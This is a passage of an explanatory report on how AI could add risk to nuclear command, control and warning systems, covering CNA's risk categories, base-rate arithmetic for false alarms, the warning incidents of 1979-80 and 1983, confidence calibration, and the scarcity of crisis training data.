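# Technical sources of AI-related nuclear risk: performance, training data, task fit and interactions between systems

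## Where could AI enter nuclear operations, and what could go wrong?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders and carry their orders to its forces. In the United States, it comprises perhaps 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Department of Defense is replacing many of these systems, which is partly why artificial intelligence has become a practical question. Software that classifies sensor readings, sorts intelligence reports or drafts options for a commander could be added at many points in the new equipment.

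Whether AI should enter nuclear operations is disputed, because the same software could prevent some errors and cause others. The main technical worries are that a system performs badly, that it learned from the wrong data, that it is given a task it does not suit, or that several systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. The public record contains no nuclear incident caused by AI, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from older failures of warning systems, from conventional military software, from simulations and from statistical reasoning.

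### From launch to order

Intercontinental missiles launched from Russia would reach the United States in 30 minutes or less (The Japan Times, 2017). Missiles fired from near American shores might take only half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). If the president wants to retaliate before the first warheads land, detection, assessment, decision and launch must all happen within that time.

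Satellites are usually the first to detect a missile launch. Their infrared sensors pick up the rocket's heat and send the data to command centres in near-real time, while radars on the ground scan for the missile itself. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), signal-processing software compares these readings with preset thresholds, for instance for the strength of a heat signature or the shape of a ballistic trajectory, and generates an alert when the readings exceed them. In the American system, an alert requires detections from at least two different and independent kinds of sensor, so a radar or an aircraft must confirm a satellite's report. This rule guards against a fault or natural phenomenon that fools only one kind of sensor.

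The alert goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other sources. Decision-support software helps them by computing each incoming weapon's trajectory, predicted point of impact and arrival time, and by comparing the tracks with intelligence databases for signs that the alarm is false. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the president would then join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense. Military advisers can make recommendations, but only the president can order a launch.

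Analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2020), said that the war room would then carry out the order "in a minute or so" and that the land-based Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes. Submarines receive their orders from very-low-frequency transmitters, whose signals penetrate seawater to a certain depth, and aircraft can relay messages if an attack has knocked out the ground stations.

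The ten-minute limit applies only if a president wants to launch before enemy warheads arrive. Submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate afterwards, and some analysts outside the US government have questioned whether the country should keep the option of prompt launch, because the time pressure could lead to an accidental war. Much of the case for faster software therefore depends on a deadline that is partly a result of policy.

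AI could enter every stage of this sequence, from the sensors that identify a missile and the fusion of their data to the advice that reaches the president and the routing of the order. Outside this sequence, AI could also inform strategic warning, which is a judgement, made before any launch, about whether an adversary is preparing to attack. Early warning, by contrast, begins after a launch (Saltini and colleagues use "strategic warning" for both). Planners could also use AI to choose targets, and engineers could build it into missile guidance.

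### Three bad outcomes

Nuclear forces must always carry out an order from a leader with the authority to give it, and they must never fire or detonate under any other circumstances. Specialists call the tension between these demands the always/never dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, gives the example of an AI system that recognises faces or fingerprints and opens the door at a weapon storage site. Wrongly refusing the authorised crew could prevent a valid order from being carried out, while wrongly admitting someone else would let an outsider reach the weapons. A stricter setting makes wrongful admissions rarer but wrongful refusals more common. Adding safeguards does not simply remove the problem, because they add parts to an already complex system, and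 those parts can affect each other in ways their designers did not intend.

CNA sorts the possible harm into three outcomes. One is nuclear mission failure, in which an ordered nuclear strike does not work as intended because a communications link, missile, warhead or release procedure fails, or because the enemy's defences succeed. McDonnell and colleagues argue that a failed strike would be dangerous because it would reveal both extreme hostility and weakness, giving the intended victim a strong incentive to launch its own weapons and disarm the attacker before it could try again. They also state their assumption that the US government would want to avoid a failed strike. A reader who doesn't share that assumption could give this outcome less weight without disputing the technical analysis.

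Accidental or unauthorised use is a nuclear launch or detonation without a valid order. It has never happened, though McDonnell and colleagues call the list of American and Russian near misses "uncomfortably long".

Leadership decision escalation is a leader's deliberate choice to use nuclear weapons. The choice may rest on a mistake, as when a president orders a strike because of a false alarm, or a leader in a conventional war wrongly believes the enemy is attacking the country's nuclear command system. A strike ordered on a false alarm belongs in this category rather than among accidents because the order is valid and the weapons work as designed. The category also includes leaders who understand their situation correctly and conclude that nuclear use is their least bad option. CNA separated mistaken and reasoned decisions in its workshops but merged them in the published study. Keeping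 them separate would have been more useful for assessing AI, because better information could prevent a mistaken decision without affecting a reasoned one.

### CNA's list of technical causes

McDonnell and colleagues connect these outcomes to several features of AI systems, four of which can cause harm without anybody intending it:

- Performance: a system fails at its own job, for instance when early-warning software flags a loss of contact with some sensors as a likely attack and the real cause is a technical fault.
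- Training data: most of the available data describe peacetime competition, because crises and wars are rare and seldom alike, yet the systems would have to work in crises and wars.
- Task fit, which the study calls "alignment between AI tools and tasks": somebody applies AI to a problem too complex for it, or one that nobody can reduce to a form the software can handle.
- Interactions: one system passes its error to the next in a tightly coupled design, that is, one that leaves little time to notice and stop it, as when a faulty map of enemy air defences feeds the software that plans a bomber's route.

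The fifth item on CNA's list, deliberate interference, differs from the first four because it requires an adversary who tries to corrupt the system. The study deals separately with human factors, such as misplaced trust, and with leaders' beliefs about the military balance.

Performance, training data, task fit and interactions between systems overlap as sources of risk. If early-warning software trained only on peacetime data raised a false alarm in a crisis, the failure would involve both training data and performance. If the alarm went straight into a second program, it would also involve interaction between systems. The list is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for faults than for assigning each accident to a single category.

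CNA's method affects how much confidence its analysis deserves. The team reviewed the literature on AI and nuclear operations, then used open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin to compile a matrix of what the United States, Russia and China had done or were exploring. From that matrix, it imagined the AI-enabled nuclear forces that each country might field around 2035. Finally, it held two day-long workshops with the same design but different participants, drawn from government, universities and think tanks. These specialists received descriptions of the imagined forces and a loose conflict scenario, and brainstormed how the forces might interact.

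A procedure like this brings together people who know how launch orders travel and people who know how software fails, so it can identify a wide range of mechanisms, including some that neither group would have found alone. It cannot show how often any of them would occur, or which of the four sources of risk matters most. McDonnell and colleagues call the workshops' findings hypotheses, and nearly every example in the study describes something that "could" happen. The starting material also shaped the results to some extent. The team had excluded from the 2035 forces any use of AI that it considered infeasible, and it assumed that nuclear use would most likely arise from a major conventional war. CNA finished the matrix in 2022, before chatbots became common in offices. The study lists four areas in which AI could reduce nuclear risk, including giving leaders more time to decide, and concludes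 that the net effect will depend on what countries build and how.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

CNA defines AI broadly, as the ability of a computer to perform tasks commonly associated with intelligent beings. By that definition, AI has been part of nuclear operations since the late 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE began correlating radar tracks of approaching bombers and directing interceptors towards them. The definition covers at least three kinds of software that fail in different ways.

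Rule-based automation follows instructions that people have written. For example, a programmer might specify that a heat signature above a certain strength, combined with a ballistic trajectory, triggers an alert. The same readings will always produce the same result, and an engineer can read the rule and judge whether it is good. If it is bad, somebody wrote it badly or failed to foresee a case. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early-warning systems rely on this kind of software and pass their findings to human operators for validation. They add that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

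Developers train a classifier on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect the examples, label them (missile, aircraft, satellite, nothing) and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. The finished model assigns each new reading to a category, usually with a score. In deep learning, the model has many layers of numbers, which helps it handle complicated patterns such as images but makes it much harder to inspect. A classifier can pick up regularities that no programmer would have thought to write down, but it learns only from its examples and can also pick up accidental patterns in them.

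A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, with no fixed list of possible answers. An officer could ask it to summarise two hundred intelligence reports, explain why an adversary has moved its submarines or recommend a response, and it would reply fluently each time. This flexibility makes it attractive, but its errors can be harder to detect than a classifier's. Someone can compare a classifier's category with what the object turned out to be, whereas a wrong but well-written assessment may contain no single statement that anyone can check in the time available.

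"AI in early warning" may refer to a threshold an engineer set decades ago or to a neural network Northrop Grumman is still developing, and commentators do not always say which.

### What is in use in 2026

The software known to be in service in the American warning and command system is mostly of the older kind. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes early warning as semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the output. CNA's matrix also lists the automated fusion of data from several sensors and the automated transmission of launch orders as already implemented. In 2022, CNA could not tell whether the United States had gone beyond such "classic AI" in warning of an attack.

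Machine learning has at least come close to nuclear operations. Mishra and Reiner point to Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the organisation that watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators previously had to consult in separate systems. This description comes from a 2021 news report and doesn't make clear how much of Pathfinder's output is used to assess a nuclear attack rather than for ordinary air defence.

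Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. It is a classifier in the narrow sense, and it would be a direct part of the warning sequence.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, went further in September 2026 when it asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to the request, as quoted by Military Times, the unit wants software that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of threats from missiles and in space. The software should deliver results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. It should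 produce alerts with confidence scores for use with an analyst in the loop, under human supervision or in an automated mode. It should also pass its results directly to other machines "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

That specification raises several of the technical worries at once, since it combines a system that scores its own confidence with a very short delay and a direct connection to other software. It is only a request, with proposals due on 24 September 2026, and none of the quoted passages mentions nuclear weapons. Military Times discusses the project in connection with missile defence and the shortage of interceptors. The link to nuclear command is an inference, but a fair one, because most of the systems in American NC3 support both conventional and nuclear missions, as Saltini and colleagues note. A tool bought for missile defence could therefore come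 to inform nuclear warning without anybody deciding to put AI into nuclear command.

Other uses of AI are proposals. US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order, told Congress in 2025 that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same statement it spoke of bridging "the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that little had been adopted there. Saltini and colleagues, by contrast, think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is that the American nuclear weapons laboratories have been testing commercial language models, but testing a model on research tasks is very different from depending on one in a warning centre. CNA's matrix classes the most ambitious uses, such as software that would follow a leaders' conference and present them with suitable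 courses of action, as merely possible.

There is already a commercial market for AI in strategic warning. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a polemical article in The New Republic, reports that Rhombus Power holds a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. It also reports that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions the firm's product made in 2023 were correct. Without knowing what the predictions were about, we can conclude almost nothing about how well the product would warn of nuclear attacks.

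Two 2026 accounts of how far AI has entered nuclear operations conflict less than they appear to. In June, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon. They mentioned continuing work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications, and said the department's attention is on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. In September, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. She counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations and the wider information environment, much of which also serves conventional forces, and she names no particular nuclear system. Scharre and Depp are describing the Pentagon's priorities. AI could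 well be a low priority inside nuclear command and still reach it through the intelligence that nuclear commanders read.

Public information about Russia and China is thinner and older, and most of what follows describes the situation in 2022, when CNA completed its matrix. The study uses the standard probability terms of American intelligence agencies, in which "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent. By its estimate, Russia had almost certainly installed AI-enabled modelling of the military and political situation in its National Defense Management Center, which would be relevant to strategic warning, and was very likely upgrading its warning radars with AI. Russian military writers insist on a human in the loop for nuclear operations, but McDonnell and colleagues say questions remain about Perimetr, a system for ensuring retaliation that reportedly permits some automated operation.

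They found very little about China in authoritative sources, but judged that it had almost certainly used older techniques to automate parts of the command of its land-based missiles, including the transmission of orders. They found no direct evidence that China was pursuing AI for early warning, but put the chance at roughly even because of its general enthusiasm for military AI and its own complaints about weak warning systems. China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons does not show what software its warning officers use.

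## How accurate would an AI warning system have to be?

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. A single accuracy figure such as "99 per cent" does not distinguish between these errors or account for the base rate, which is how often nuclear attacks occur. Because attacks are so rare, a system could judge almost every sensor reading correctly and still be wrong nearly every time it raised an alarm.

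### Setting the threshold

Rule-based software and classifiers both issue an alert when the strength or score of a reading passes a threshold. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, call the results of machine learning "fundamentally probabilistic". With either kind of software, the readings from missiles and harmless objects overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more missiles but causes more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect.

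The American system faced the same trade-off long before machine learning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explained that the satellites compared each heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, but other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. The sensors had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming their operators with irrelevant detections, a balance the senators called "a continuing problem".

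A better sensor or a better-trained classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed launches, because it distinguishes missiles from other things more accurately. Moving the alarm threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A developer who reports fewer false alarms should therefore also report how the number of missed launches changed.

Which error matters more depends partly on a country's plans. A missed attack does the most harm to a country that plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive, and less to one that would retaliate afterwards from submarines. The chance of a miss can also depend on the size of the attack. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but was less dependable against smaller ones.

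### How often would an alarm be real?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose an AI system judges 10,000 sensor events a year and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless events as an attack. It will raise an average of 0.1 false alarms a year, or one every ten years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks. It will raise an average of 0.00099 correct alarms a year.

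Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real. In this case, it amounts to dividing the real alarms by all the alarms:

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

In whole numbers, 100,000 years of unchanged conditions would include 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. It would also raise 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,099 alarms would be real, even though it judged 99.999 per cent of harmless events correctly.

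Better detection would hardly help, because even if the system caught every attack, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, false alarms would have to be as rare as detected attacks, at roughly one in a thousand years, or one in about 10 million events. For nine in ten to be real, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 90 million events.

Changing the threshold would alter the balance, as these other invented settings show. They assume the same 10,000 events a year and the same 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of attack.

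| Threshold | Real attacks detected | Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| High | 90% | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 8% |

At the high setting, the system misses one attack in ten and its alarms are still wrong more than nine times out of ten.

An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis because the chance of attack is higher. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system is real about 9 per cent of the time. If it is 1 in 10, the figure is about 50 per cent. A crisis also concentrates the danger in a short period, which leaves less time for false alarms. If the chance of attack is 1 in 100 in a single month, the system would raise about 0.008 false alarms on average in that month, and an alarm would be real about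 54 per cent of the time.

That last figure holds only if the false-alarm rate stays the same, which is doubtful. Opponents in a crisis move forces, hold exercises and test missiles, all of which produce more sensor readings that could be mistaken for an attack. If false alarms tripled during the dangerous month, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 54 to about 28 per cent.

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of nuclear attack, so a leader's belief in an alarm must rest partly on a guess about the adversary. An officer who thinks the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 1,000 will overestimate the chance that an alarm is real about ninefold. It's reasonable to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but part of the added confidence comes from the political judgement that made people nervous, and the sensor does not correct that judgement if it is wrong.

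### The American warnings of 1979 and 1980

The United States once published enough about its warning system to show how often officers had to assess ambiguous detections. Duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" whenever the data needed evaluation. If the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president.

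Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, and another 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980, there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. In other words, officers evaluated a possible threat to the continent about twice a week for eighteen months. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980, and there had never been a missile attack conference. The causes of the four were:

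- 3 October 1979: a radar picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system generated a false launch and impact report.
- 9 November 1979: somebody inadvertently fed simulated data into the warning computers, which then indicated a mass raid.
- 15 March 1980: the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one of them produced an unusual prediction of the area under threat.
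- 3 June 1980: a bad chip in a communications computer produced false indications of attack.

If the chance of attack in 1979 was 1 in 1,000, a detection that led officers to evaluate a possible threat had roughly a 1-in-80,000 chance of being a real attack. The chance was still only about 1 in 2,000 for a detection that led to a threat assessment conference, which happened about twice a year. Both figures combine official conference counts with an assumed chance of attack.

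The staged procedure made a low threshold tolerable. Calling a few duty officers to a conference takes little effort, so the sensors could report almost anything suspicious, and people could reserve more serious steps for the few cases that survived scrutiny. The later stages were more disruptive. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater considered these precautions sensible and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. They were more worried about the confusion that followed, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack preceded by stray and erroneous data. False alarms can therefore also increase the chance of missing a real attack.

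The count of conferences leaves out some of the most relevant faults in the system's history. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, describes an error on 28 May 1980 that lasted six seconds and led to no action. Before June 1980, the operators kept no record of false data from computers and communications equipment, although their spokesmen estimated that such errors occurred two or three times a year.

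### What the Soviet satellites saw in September 1983

The best-known failure of a warning sensor occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked reports from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system falsely reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, then four more.

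Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed what had probably happened. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its elongated orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. It viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which Soviet designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb more of the sunlight reflected from the Earth. That night, just after the equinox, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun. If there were high clouds over the base, they could have reflected intense infrared light into the sensor, with little atmosphere in the way to weaken it. The reflection would have resembled a rocket's hot exhaust.

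Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, since nobody has shown that the clouds were there. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began dedicating a satellite in a different orbit to watching the same missile fields from another angle, which fits the explanation because sunlight could not blind both views at once.

According to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, the computer rated the first detection as having "high reliability", and after further reports the warning changed from a launch to a missile attack. In Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, the detections came from different clouds reflecting sunlight into the same satellite, so they were repetitions of one error, even though their growing number seemed to strengthen the evidence for an attack.

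Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so starting a nuclear war with five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the satellite system, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes. Neither the telescope nor the ground radars confirmed the launches, but the lack of radar contact was weaker evidence at first than it may seem, because the radars would not have detected real missiles until minutes later.

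Bayes' rule shows why the small number of missiles was such good evidence of a false alarm. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with about five missiles, while nearly all false alarms would show about that many. Seeing five missiles would then lower the chance that an alarm was real from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. But this reasoning depends on Petrov's belief about how the United States would attack. If the United States had opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real warning.

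Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his part. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) explains that an alarm would not have led directly to a Soviet launch. The leadership could have responded with a preliminary command, which made the forces physically able to receive a launch order. It would then normally have waited for confirmation, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering retaliation. Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything based on the information from that night.

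The Soviet procedure could therefore tolerate a fairly serious sensor failure. A country that launched on warning alone would have much less protection. Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned that option since 2020, although Podvig cautions that this doesn't make it the preferred one.

The 1983 alarm also shows a weakness in the invented example, which spreads errors evenly over the year. That failure required a particular alignment of sun, satellite and missile field, and the Soviet Union had made the satellites part of its command system only that year. A satellite with a low average error rate can still be unreliable on a few predictable nights.

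### What AI could improve

These failures strengthen the case for both better software and caution. Modern satellites produce far more detections than people can comfortably examine. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article by the US Space Force's procurement command, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Here "false alarm" means a false track, which is a detection that turns out not to be a missile. This is a weaker meaning than in the rest of this discussion, because most false tracks never become a warning of attack.

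Northrop Grumman's machine-learning software addresses this problem. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software could have removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event, according to Sodders. The company's web page *Ground Systems* gives a reduction of 70 per cent. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use by early 2025.

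An 80 per cent reduction would leave about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200. This would help operators substantially, because they could spend more time on each doubtful case. If false attack warnings fell by the same proportion, the invented system would raise 0.02 false alarms a year instead of 0.1, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1 to nearly 5 per cent.

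The benefit for nuclear warning may be smaller. The result comes from the organisations developing and buying the software, and Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks in the study were real. If the mix resembled daily operations, only about 80 were, which is too few to establish a very low miss rate even though none were missed. The record from 1979 and 1980 also suggests that many serious false alarms begin outside the part of the system this software examines. A comparable classifier for radar might have recognised the falling rocket body, but it couldn't have stopped a bad chip from corrupting messages downstream of the sensors, and the missiles in the Soviet training launch were real.

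Other kinds of AI might catch some of those failures. Agahi suggests software could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate faulty equipment. It could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, much as the older satellites did, but with more data and finer distinctions.

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) thinks that AI may only slightly improve the speed and quality of an already advanced warning system. He would instead develop an algorithm to generate arguments that no attack is happening when everybody fears one. Developers would train it on past false alerts and warning-system failures, and it would check an alert from several perspectives, not only the technical one. Sankaran bases the idea on people such as Petrov, who offered another explanation when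 the technology pointed towards war.

The proposal is attractive because it uses software to guard against the most dangerous error. A leader with only minutes to decide may struggle to think of innocent explanations, and advisers may hesitate to offer them. A program could at least list the known causes of similar alarms and show which ones the current data cannot rule out.

However, its advice would be useful only if it distinguished false alarms from real attacks. A program that argued equally persuasively against every alarm would provide no evidence about any of them, and one that persuaded a leader to ignore a real attack would have caused a miss. The important measure is how often the program dismisses false alarms compared with how often it dismisses real ones. Past false alerts can help developers estimate the first rate, although Hruby and Miller note that there are few data on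 failures of early-warning systems. Developers can't estimate the second rate from past attacks because there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

### Adding an independent check

Sankaran's algorithm would be a second check on the first alarm, and the invented example can show how much it might help. Suppose it rejects 99 per cent of false alarms and confirms 99 per cent of real ones, and that its errors are independent of the first system's.

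The original system raised 0.1 false alarms a year. Only 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years, would now get through. Real alarms would fall slightly, from 0.00099 to about 0.00098 a year. The chance that a surviving alarm was real would therefore be:

0.00098 ÷ (0.00098 + 0.001) ≈ 0.495, or about half.

This is a large improvement over 1 per cent, even though the check is much less accurate than the original system, which wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000. The check can be less accurate because it examines only the rare events that have already caused an alarm.

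The check also raises the share of attacks missed from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, because it wrongly dismisses 1 per cent of the attacks that the first system detects. With another independent check of the same quality, an alarm that passed both checks would be about 99 per cent likely to be real, but about 3 per cent of attacks would be missed.

The American rule requires a second kind of sensor to confirm an alert, but the same kind of sensor can be a good check on one alarm and cause another. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms in the American and Soviet or Russian systems. In three, officers decided against recommending a response when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. In the fourth, the satellites were the source of the error.

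Independence matters more in this calculation than the 99 per cent figure, because two systems that share errors would provide much less protection. An independent check may also take time. According to Hart and Goldwater, the northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. A leader who wanted to launch before the warheads landed would have to spend part of the available time waiting for the radars to confirm the alarm.

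### What a confidence score means

Software may attach a confidence score to an alert, as the Pentagon's 2026 request for a threat-analysis system requires. The score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. If a classifier labels 1,000 tracks as missiles with 90 per cent confidence, about 900 of them should be missiles. If only 700 are, the classifier is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

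Engineers often measure calibration by dividing a system's past answers into bands by stated confidence. They find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated system.

Calibration is different from the ability to tell missiles from other objects. With 1,200 false tracks for every real one, a classifier could give each track the same 0.08 per cent chance of being a missile. It would be very well calibrated on average but useless for sorting tracks. Another classifier can rank the most suspicious tracks correctly while far overstating the chance that each is a missile.

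A change in the base rate can produce that kind of overconfidence. Suppose developers train and test a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, and a score of 99 per cent is perfectly calibrated on this mixture. In operation, the classifier encounters 1,200 false tracks for each missile. If missiles and false tracks each look the same as they did in testing, a score of 99 per cent now corresponds to only about an 8 per cent chance that the object is a missile. Developers can correct the score if they know the operational base rate. The people who receive it must then know that it has been corrected, because an officer who discounts it again for the rarity of missiles will count that rarity twice.

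They must also know what event the score describes. "Ninety per cent" could be the chance that an object is a missile, that the missile is heading for the United States, or that a nuclear attack has begun. In March 1980, a perfectly calibrated missile detector could correctly have given the Soviet training launch a score near 100 per cent, even though the launch was not an attack. Engineers can check such a detector's calibration against thousands of identified tracks, but they have no comparable set of nuclear attacks for checking an "attack" score.

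The "high reliability" rating that the Soviet computer gave its first detection in 1983 could have had the same limitation. One confident mistake doesn't prove that a system is badly calibrated, since even events with a 99 per cent probability fail to occur one time in a hundred. To judge the rating, Petrov would have needed to know how often earlier detections with the same rating had been real launches. The system was very new, so he would have had few earlier detections to go on.

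In the published results for Northrop Grumman's software, it removed 80 per cent of false tracks at one setting while keeping all the real ones, but this doesn't establish whether a track with a stated confidence of 90 per cent is a missile nine times out of ten.

### Missile guidance and access to weapons

Poor performance could also cause harm in systems that aren't designed to warn of attack. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a missile that uses AI to change its route around enemy defences during flight. If the guidance fails, the nuclear mission could fail too. The base-rate problem largely disappears here, because the system doesn't have to find a rare event among thousands of harmless ones. If guidance fails on 2 per cent of flights, an average of one in fifty launched missiles will fail for that reason. This average can still mislead if a single software fault affects every missile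 of the same type, because a leader who fired several would lose them all together.

The threshold and the base rate also matter for McDonnell and colleagues' other example, a face or fingerprint check at a weapon store. Suppose authorised people request entry 10,000 times a year and the system wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, or ten a year. If an intruder tries the door only once in ten years, about 99 per cent of all refusals will be mistakes, even if the system stops nearly every intruder.

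In peacetime, a guard can resolve a mistaken refusal by checking a second form of identification. The guard may also learn that refusals usually mean a faulty reader, which would make it easier for the rare intruder to get in. During a war, a crew with a valid order might not have time for the second check. Engineers can at least measure how often the reader refuses authorised people and admits unauthorised ones by having thousands of each try the door, and they can repeat the test whenever they change the threshold.

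## What can an AI system learn from when there has been no nuclear war?

Developers have plenty of examples for training software to recognise a missile. American operators track thousands of potential missile events a month, and test flights and conventional wars supply real launches. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. The only two nuclear weapons used in war fell from propeller-driven bombers in 1945. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, who once led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, asked at a Washington debate in January 2025 what training data anyone would use for nuclear war and answered that, thankfully, there are none.

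Many of the tasks planners have in mind fall between these extremes. To judge whether an adversary is preparing to strike, software would have to learn from past crises such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American nuclear alert during the 1973 Middle East war and the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil. The leaders, weapons and warning systems were different each time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that such crises are rare and depend on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. She warns that software trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a similar point about conventional war, arguing that records of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan are poor guides to today's conflicts.

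With so few cases, software can easily treat a coincidence as a pattern. Suppose a developer has records of ten crises and wants to predict which of them led to a nuclear alert. Each record lists 1,000 yes-or-no facts, from troop movements to the day of the week. Suppose also that none of these facts is related to alerts, and that each is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the rest. Any one fact has a 1-in-1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes by luck, and the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62 per cent. If one does, it will be useless for predicting later alerts, but the developer would need data from another crisis to discover this.

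Breaking Defense also notes that human analysts have no more crises to learn from than the software does. They can reason about what an adversary wants and fears, but they can't check that reasoning against a record of nuclear attacks either.

### Losing contact in peace and in war

Most records come from peacetime, so software for use in a crisis is exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a system's training data and the conditions in which people use it. Developers can correct for a change in the base rate alone if they know the new rate, but a change in what a reading means is harder to correct for.

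Training data could easily cause the error that McDonnell and colleagues attribute to poor performance, in which warning software mistakes a loss of contact with its sensors for an attack. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an attacker would cut contact with the sensors in 90 per cent of nuclear attacks, and that technical faults cut it on 1 per cent of peaceful days. A loss of contact is then 90 times as likely on a day of attack as on a peaceful day, so it is correct for the software to treat it as strong evidence of an attack.

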